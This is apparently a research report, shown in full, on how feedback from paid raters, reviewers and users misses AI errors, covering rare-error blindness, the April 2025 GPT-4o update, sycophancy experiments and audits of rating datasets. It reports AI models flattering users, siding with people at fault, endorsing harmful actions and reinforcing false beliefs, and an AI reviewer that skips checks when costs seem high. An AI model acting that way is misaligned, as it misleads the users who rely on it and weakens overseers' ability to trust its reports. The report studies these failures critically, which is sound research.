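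Other raters work under worse conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite public reporting of low take-home pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes and little psychological support. Most of this reporting concerns people who moderate content or label harmful material. Much less is publicly known about raters who compare ordinary chatbot answers.

Paying for accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On Epping and colleagues' labelling platform, the winner of each contest got $30 and anyone below twelfth place got nothing. The yes-or-no version ranked contestants by their accuracy on the known images. If 20% of these are blasts, someone who answers "no" every time is 80% accurate. The contestants' misses and false alarms imply that they were about 80–85% accurate on the unlabelled images, so their effort to find blasts gained them very little. The problem gets worse as errors become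 rarer. If 2% of an AI system's answers are wrong, a rater who approves everything is 98% accurate.

This kind of scoring discourages reporting, because a rater who suspects a rare error will usually score better by keeping quiet. Scoring raters on agreement with the majority would do the same whenever the majority misses the error.

It is less clear how much harm time pressure does. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that this also increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues mention an experiment where forced delays did help. In their own analysis, time limits did not reliably change the size of the low-prevalence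 effect, but experiments with tight limits usually had simpler images.

These results may not apply to AI output. Someone searching an image has all the evidence on the screen, but a rater needs time to verify a date or run a program. Time pressure therefore probably matters more for AI raters, mainly because it makes them inspect less. Consistent with this, some developers in Newman and colleagues' survey reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, though a survey can't show how many errors they missed as a result.

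### Approving an AI agent's work

People who approve an agent's code or its requests to run commands face many of the same pressures. They can approve with one click but have to explain an objection. If the agent is usually right, they also learn not to expect errors.

A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low recorded error rate. If 10% of an agent's proposals are bad and a reviewer catches 30% of those, about the same share as the doctors caught, the reviewer approves 97% of all proposals. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if the agent had improved until only 3% were bad.

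The approval rate for proposals that are known to be bad is much more informative. In this example it is 70% for the lenient reviewer and zero for the perfect one. Biro and colleagues could measure the doctors' performance because the errors were planted. Records of whether a reviewer opened the changed files or ran the tests would also help separate reviewers who didn't look from those who looked and saw nothing wrong.

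Some developers use another AI system as the reviewer instead, but AI judges that check clinical notes are especially bad at noticing missing information, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed omissions about as often as other errors, so people and AI judges may miss different errors.

An AI reviewer may miss errors it could recognise because it chooses not to look for them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-drafted summaries of three companies' financial results. It could look up the companies' statements one line at a time, and the researchers could set the error rate and tell the model what it was. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from one to the other near the point where the costs given in the prompt made checking worthwhile. It corrected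 the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors because it had not looked up the relevant lines.

This closely matches how the auditor in the inspection game behaves. The experiment shows how much depends on the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, though it doesn't show that people make the same calculation. The model could get that rate from its prompt, but a human reviewer usually has to infer it from past approvals, which leave out the errors that earlier reviewers missed.

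## Why do users reward agreement and seldom complain?

Paid raters usually have no personal stake in an answer, but users often do. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle a quarrel or assess a business idea probably hopes for a particular reply. Users may therefore overlook or even reward sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

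### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an "early assessment" and says that each change may have played a part, so the episode doesn't show that the thumbs data alone was responsible.

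OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the launch, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The results of the offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the company's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

Some expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

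OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the update, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. Training had already rewarded the model for answers that attract a thumbs-up, so you would expect it to get better ratings whether or not its answers had improved.

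OpenAI launched the model because of its good numbers, despite the testers' vague unease. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The testers had noticed something and reported it, but OpenAI gave their report too little weight.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It monitored the model for two days after the release, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

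In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its fuller account, it also commits to testing for sycophancy before each launch, taking hands-on testing more seriously, and in some cases letting volunteers try a model early. It would also treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts might have been enough to stop the April update.

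### How people rate advice that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments that found the same preference as the A/B test. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

Researchers first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

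Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did in response to ordinary requests for advice. This appears to mean 49 percentage points above a human rate of 39%, which would put the models' rate at about 88%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The researchers did not tell them that the forum had judged the person whose role they took to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI system over eight rounds. The table shows how much sycophancy changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

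| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I trust its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
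| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

The second experiment varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system. They rated the supposed AI replies lower, but those replies influenced them just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

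These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral group (people often took "neutral" replies as agreement), so it is unclear whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. The answer makes little difference to training, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether a tactful correction could score as well as flattery.

The third experiment is more realistic than the others but harder to interpret, because no outsider judged who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts. Some participants may have deserved the support they got. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, and anyone who lost a friend over the advice might have rated it differently a month later.

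### Do preference data favour agreement?

The idea that human feedback teaches sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Mrinank Sharma and others found that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. Both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

More recent work suggests that this preference is real but small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between AI answers. An AI judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user and assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In about 92% of the cases checked, the judge matched the human verdict on whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

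| Collection | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem implies that strong optimisation can turn even a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. But many of the users' claims were valid, and people often preferred agreement most strongly when it was appropriate.

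The results for mistaken claims differ between the three collections. When a user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In HH-RLHF the margin was 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer had a slight advantage. Chatbot Arena is the most like thumbs data, because people there judge answers to their own questions. Its margin in favour of agreement was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points). This is some evidence that users reward agreement more than outsiders do, but it isn't conclusive, because the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may have been better in other ways.

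In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge. They point out that many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy without testing the stages before it. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, developers teach a model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

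Training on example answers caused the biggest change. Scores on a measure of how readily models validate users and protect their self-image rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. Human preferences may still have contributed, since developers can take example answers from existing models, which may have learned to please people from earlier ratings. The models were also small and didn't learn from a stream of thumbs ratings as GPT-4o did. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that sycophancy comes mainly from users' approval, because developers who choose flattering examples can produce it before anyone has rated the model's answers.

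### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent measurements conflict on whether sycophancy is getting better or worse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied requests for personal guidance in a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Its automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for spirituality.

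Anthropic used what it learned to train its next models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The company also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

By contrast, Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford comparison of models from different developers. The researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known quirks, using the original prompts from papers published between 2022 and 2025. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, but three had become stronger, including sycophancy.

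Both findings could be right, because they concern different models and different prompts. Sycophancy scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's input as a question instead of an assertion changes the result substantially. It notes that most studies rely on automated judges whose ratings nobody has compared with human perceptions of sycophancy.

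Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts designed to tempt them into agreeing, and placed a profile of the user before some of them. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer result suggests there may be one, at least when a profile comes immediately before the question.

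### Ratings of conversations that could harm the user

The best field evidence about users' ratings comes from Anthropic's records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgements that aren't really theirs, or prompt them to act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's theory of persecution or write every message the user sends to a partner.

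Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred about once in every 1,300 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred:

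- Users who had apparently acted against their values, or adopted judgements that weren't their own, gave lower ratings than average. Many of those who had sent messages written by Claude said that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".
- Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. Most of them expressed no regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

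People therefore did complain about some harmful conversations, but mainly when they could tell something had gone wrong. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of harm. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message the next day and didn't return to say so.

The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. A thumbs-up in this data applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a conversation in which the AI was more cautious. People who leave ratings may also be unusual. Anthropic expects them to rate conversations that were especially helpful or bad.

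Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, serving as a reward model, favours disempowering answers as users do. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected the best using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This preference model apparently didn't favour them as users did, but it didn't do much to reduce them either.

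### Four reasons for silence

Users may fail to report a sycophantic answer because they like it, because they don't notice the problem, because they gain little from rating it, or because they rephrase the question or leave instead. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

The best-supported explanation is that users reward agreement because they like the answer. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive sycophantic or critical advice, so the difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to flattery-seekers choosing the sycophantic advice. Anthropic's ratings and OpenAI's A/B test also fit this explanation.

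There is also fairly good evidence that people fail to notice what is wrong with an agreeable answer. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude kept rating those conversations well. The two explanations overlap, since people may like an answer because they haven't noticed its flaws. Showing users what happened next could help those who didn't notice, but people who knowingly prefer comfort to accuracy may go on rewarding agreement.

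It is plausible that users gain little from rating answers, but none of these studies tested this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so one person's rating could hardly affect the answers they got later. Rating can also reduce a user's privacy. On Claude's website, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, and someone who has just received bad advice about a marriage may not want to share it.

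This report also has no direct count of users who rephrase or leave instead of complaining. Similarly, Tang and colleagues suspected that developers quietly repair an agent's code, and mildly dissatisfied eBay buyers rarely left a bad rating. But sycophancy may be different, because people are more likely to leave when they are criticised. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to return to the adviser that had disagreed with them. A developer that measures success by how many users return could therefore end up penalising honest answers.

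A hypothetical example shows how these reasons can combine. Suppose 1,000 users ask a chatbot about quarrels in which they were at fault. If it takes their side, 900 are pleased, while 100 recognize the flattery and are annoyed. If it tells them they were wrong, 600 accept this and 400 resent it. If 2% of the satisfied users leave a thumbs-up and 10% of the annoyed ones leave a thumbs-down, the flattering answers get 18 thumbs up and 10 down, or 64% positive ratings. The honest answers get 12 up and 40 down, or 23% positive.

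Annoyed users in this example are five times as likely to leave a rating as contented ones, but the record still favours flattery. Getting more people to complain wouldn't fix it, because many of the extra complaints would be about honest answers. (The numbers are invented. How many real failures draw no complaint is a question for audits of feedback records.)

### When agreement is reasonable and complaints work

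Approval of agreement is sometimes deserved. Users are often right, and a model that argued with them anyway would be less accurate and less pleasant. In HH-RLHF, people's preference for agreement was 15.1 points for valid claims about their own actions, compared with 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. Someone who describes a bereavement may reasonably want sympathy before advice. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the high ratings they found could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and that deferring isn't always harmful. The extra "wet blanket" responses from Sonnet 5 show that a developer can push a model too far against agreement.

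The GPT-4o episode is also evidence against the idea that users stay silent. Gubailovsky reports that users complained about a chatbot that praised any idea, even a plainly harmful one. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up". The complaints led it to begin withdrawing the update four days after the release started, though its own tests had not stopped the launch.

The flattery was probably easier to notice because it was extreme and arrived within a couple of days. Regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. A mild or gradual change would give them less to notice. The share of rated Claude conversations with disempowerment potential rose over about a year. Sharma and colleagues detected the increase by running a classifier over the conversations, many of which users had marked with a thumbs-up, but they couldn't determine its cause.

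## What do audits of feedback records find?

An audit of a feedback record compares it with a second judgement of the same outputs. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could check a pollution reading by taking their own sample from the same chimney. Nobody can measure a chatbot's answer that directly, so audits of AI feedback rely on other people or AI systems, which also make mistakes. The results of these audits depend heavily on who gives the second judgement and what that judge can see.

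### Failures that users don't mention

The largest of these audits, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), covers 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They come from WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. The audit excludes immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

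An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified each conversation by whether it contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. A failure was visible if the user corrected the AI, complained or repeated the request, and invisible otherwise. Mixed conversations contained at least one failure of each kind.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
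| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Total | 62,557 | 100% |

About 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and a company that looked only for complaints would have noticed at most 21% of those.

The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", in which the user stopped replying without having got what they needed. The second was a plausible answer to a question the user hadn't quite asked, and the third was wrong information that the AI stated confidently and the user accepted. Each was more common than visible failure.

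Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, probably because programmers can run the code and tend to know what it should do. Answers to the wrong question were associated with creative writing, where mistakes are harder to point to.

### How much of the 79% comes from the method

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer within the conversation. Potts and Sudhof argue that these conversations don't account for most of the invisible failures, because 50% of the failures in longer conversations are still invisible.

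Their own figures, however, suggest that around 73% of the invisible failures came from users who sent only one message. This assumes that failures in one-message conversations are always invisible. All 13,189 visible and mixed failures must then come from longer conversations, where they make up half of all failures. Longer conversations would therefore contain about 26,400 failures, and one-message conversations about 36,200.

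The 50% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often users don't object to a failure when they have the chance. It could still be too low for users in general, since some people continue a conversation because something went wrong.

The walkaway pattern is also hard to verify, because a satisfied user may leave without saying anything, for example to start cooking from a good recipe. Potts and Sudhof write that "the absence of a signal IS the signal". The annotator was supposed to look for an unmet goal as well as an abrupt ending, but nobody asked the users whether they had got what they wanted.

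The AI annotators' verdicts are less certain than their high agreement suggests. Three models first tagged each turn of a conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Each annotator then classified the conversation from a summary of these tags, without seeing the conversation. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 out of 1. When they read the conversations directly, their agreement was 0.62.

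Both annotators read the same summary, so they could agree and still be wrong. At the tagging stage, agreement was 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.20 on whether the AI had made an unstated assumption. Potts and Sudhof reply that the annotators are far more capable than the models they judged and can therefore detect failures reliably. That is plausible for detecting GPT-3.5's factual mistakes, but less so for judging what a user really wanted.

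Some of the tags describe matters of taste, such as the tag for answers that give more than the user asked for. Agreement on that tag was only 0.10. A long answer may annoy one user and please another, so the 63% figure is not an ordinary error rate.

In a smaller study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and another public collection. In the 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback. Most feedback was negative, but the researchers counted rephrased requests and questions about missing details as feedback, as well as open complaints. On this broader definition, people who keep talking to a chatbot often signal that something is wrong.

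Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which found only 36% of this feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable, but any annotator that overlooks indirect objections will count some visible failures as invisible.

In the same data, praise was an unreliable guide to quality. Users tended to praise the model when it fulfilled an inappropriate request, and some used praise to coax it into further harmful tasks.

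To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the one-message prompts to two models from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1). The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, and the new ones less than 10%. This is good evidence of progress, although Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers and those of similar models, and may have missed errors that it would make itself. The 41.7% is also well below the roughly 57% that the main results imply for one-message conversations, so neither figure should be taken as precise.

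Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user ever saw the new answers. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether people complain more or less about current models. The low-prevalence effect gives some reason to expect users to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

Paid raters are supposed to look for errors, so the errors they miss are a harder test of the feedback record than the problems users don't report. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) audited paid raters' ratings at OpenAI using a "critic", a version of GPT-4 they had trained to point out problems in other models' answers.

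They trained the critic mainly on errors whose location somebody knew:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and usually made it harder to find if not.
3. They compared several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which had found the bug.
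4. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and optimised the critic against it.

The critic found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers, who came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training, had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, so lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why they missed bugs. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame the brevity of the reviews, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

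For the audit, the researchers ran the critic on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. The audit found hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks didn't involve code. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

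The 24% applies only to answers that the critic flagged. If it flagged 4,000 of 10,000 "flawless" answers, reviewers would confirm serious problems in 960, or 9.6% of the total. If it flagged only 1,000, they would confirm problems in 240, or 2.4%. The 24% is also hard to compare directly with the 6%, because the critic both selected suspicious answers and showed reviewers where to look, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

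Human confirmation was essential because the critics often invented bugs. They did this, and raised trivial objections, much more often than human reviewers did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. People working with a critic invented fewer problems than the critic did alone, so they evidently rejected some of its false claims. They may have believed others, in which case some of the "flawless" answers they marked down really were flawless.

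The audit is now mainly of historical interest because its critic was a GPT-4 model tested on short pieces of code, not on the long tasks that coding agents now carry out. Later auditors have given AI systems more responsibility. Potts and Sudhof's AI annotators classified 100,000 conversations without a person confirming each failure. This makes very large audits practical, but it removes the human check that filtered out invented problems.

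McAleese and colleagues also had to assume that better error detection would lead to better models, because testing this was too expensive. Researchers have since tried to test this assumption using a public collection of ratings.

### Re-labelling the HH-RLHF data

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs of answers, with a crowdworker's label marking one answer in each pair as more helpful or less harmful. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight reward models judge the same pairs and counted how many models agreed with each label.

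| Reward models that agreed with the person | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

In about a quarter of the comparisons, most of the reward models disagreed with the person. Not all of these disagreements are the person's errors, since reward models can be wrong and many questions have no single best answer.

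To find the reasons for the disagreements, three people re-labelled 160 comparisons, 40 from each row of the table. Unlike the original crowdworkers, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. In general, they agreed with the original label more often when more of the reward models did.

Some labels were plainly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original label favoured an answer that suggested talking to the dog to find out what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues examined comparisons where no reward model agreed with the original label and most of the new reviewers also rejected it. They classified 64% of these as clear mistakes. In another 18%, the question was subjective or people had applied different standards, and in the remaining 18% both answers were bad.

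If that sample is typical, clear mistakes that all eight reward models can detect make up less than 5% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%). This estimate is rough because the sample contained at most 40 comparisons, and it leaves out mistakes that some of the reward models share with the crowdworkers.

Even a small share of wrong entries can change the result when the alternatives are close. In February 2026, MIT News reported on a platform that ranks AI models using expert judgements, where removing 83 of the 2,575 evaluations (about 3%) changed which model came first. Many of the influential votes on such platforms may have been mistakes.

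Clear mistakes accounted for only 2% of the disagreements among the three new reviewers. About 94% came from subjective questions, different criteria or different views of how serious a flaw was. For example, one reviewer might prefer a direct answer while another prefers a follow-up question, without either being mistaken. An overseer who "corrected" such labels would replace one reasonable preference with another.

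When both answers are harmful or wrong, the problem is the limitation of comparisons that Lambert described. The comparison format itself causes the low reporting, so a more attentive rater couldn't fix it.

Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data. They reversed labels that all eight reward models contradicted, removed harmlessness comparisons with low agreement and kept most of the subjective cases. A language model trained on the result won or tied 77% of comparisons with the same model trained on the original data. This result is weaker than it sounds because the figure includes ties and comes from 100 prompts judged by another AI model, GPT-4o.

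*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. Removing suspect labels was generally safer than reversing them. The most consistent method discarded a comparison when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. On a safety dataset, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the same labels lowered it from 6.3 to 3.2.

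A suspect label isn't always wrong. When Yeh and Li examined a sample from another of the datasets, they found that many of the suspect comparisons began with just a greeting or a question too vague to answer well. Reversing the label doesn't help in such cases, and some of the original labels were right.

These experiments suggest that the feedback record contains enough bad labels to affect training, but the evidence is partly circular. The experiments use reward models to select which labels to discard, then use a separate reward model to score the result. If reward models share a bias, cleaning could make the data fit that bias without making it more accurate. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. A committee of reward models with this flaw could discard labels from crowdworkers who had correctly preferred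 the correction.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody can measure how many bad labels a cleaning method catches, or how many good ones it discards, without knowing the right answers. Planting errors, as in the study of doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages, would provide those answers, but only for the kinds of error planted.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some bad labels can be identified without a second judge because the rater contradicts themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a similar request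 worded differently.

These were extreme cases, but smaller contradictions were common. In one dataset, 20% of pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person received ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In the dataset of harm ratings, 36% did.

The researchers examined 44 cases where the same person gave different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion, and that in 14 the rater made up a view on the spot, based on what seemed important at the time. Another four looked like confusion about the task, and only one seemed to reflect a genuine view that hadn't settled. These cases differ from the legitimate disagreement in HH-RLHF, where two people may each have a stable preference.

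The less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. People who are unsure what they think may let more through. The difference could also come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Severe raters may therefore look reliable whether or not they are careful. Even a consistent rater can be inaccurate, by making the same mistake every time.

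The 18.6% therefore measures how much the verdicts depend on whose ratings are counted, not the share of labels that were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so a company would probably have to repeat some questions to identify inconsistent raters.

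### When the record looks too bad

All of these audits look for problems that the record leaves out. A record can also make an AI system look much worse than it is, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). In many products, only a few per cent of interactions get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, argue that people mostly leave these ratings when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The average then leaves out satisfied users who move on without rating.

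The most striking example comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which reports a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive but the "recovered" quality was 83%. The paper is a defensive publication, which makes an invention public so that nobody else can patent it. Its abstract describes a system for correcting biased feedback but names no deployment and gives no data. The 83% also comes from a statistical correction rather than from checking the answers.

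In the later paper, Morandi and Viswanathan tested the core method from the 2025 publication, and its estimate differed from the true quality by 26 percentage points. If the same method produced the 83% figure, the real one for that deployment could be quite different.

This test used simulated feedback. The researchers took 20,000 AI answers that GPT-4 had scored out of 10 and counted those with a score of at least 7 as good. They sorted the prompts by topic and dropped about half of the answers because their prompts fitted no clear topic. They then simulated users whose chance of leaving a rating varied by topic and was up to ten times as high after a bad answer as after a good one.

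| Estimate | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share, by GPT-4's scores | 62.5% |
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% |
| Core method of the 2025 publication | 36.4% |
| Best method in the later paper | 54.8% |

The best method had a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, and that width correctly reflected the uncertainty in its estimate. The method also benefited from its starting assumptions, which were that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. The 7% matched the average in the simulation, which drew the rate for satisfied users evenly from between 2% and 12%. A real company would have to guess these numbers. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this requires a provisional guess about quality, which is what the method is supposed to estimate.

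The simulated users also never gave a bad answer a thumbs-up. Real users sometimes reward flawed answers, as the experiments on sycophancy found. A correction that treats every thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer would therefore count flattering but flawed answers as good.

The simulation assumes that unhappy users respond more often, so it can show how large the resulting distortion would be but not whether they actually do. Among real users, the engineers in the Qwen Team's data complained far more often than they praised, while eBay buyers did the opposite. Whether complaints are over-represented probably depends on the product and on what users expect to gain by complaining.

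### How a record can be too bad and still miss most errors

The Cisco result is compatible with the audits that found unreported errors, although they seem to conflict. Potts and Sudhof measured the share of failures that draw a complaint, while Morandi and Viswanathan looked at the share of ratings that are complaints.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 interactions and fails in 170 of them, so its true quality is 83%. Twenty of the 170 users who got a bad answer leave a thumbs-down, and 10 of the 830 who got a good one leave a thumbs-up. Only 10 of the 30 ratings are positive, so the system's apparent quality is 33%, even though 150 of the 170 failures (88%) are missing from the record.

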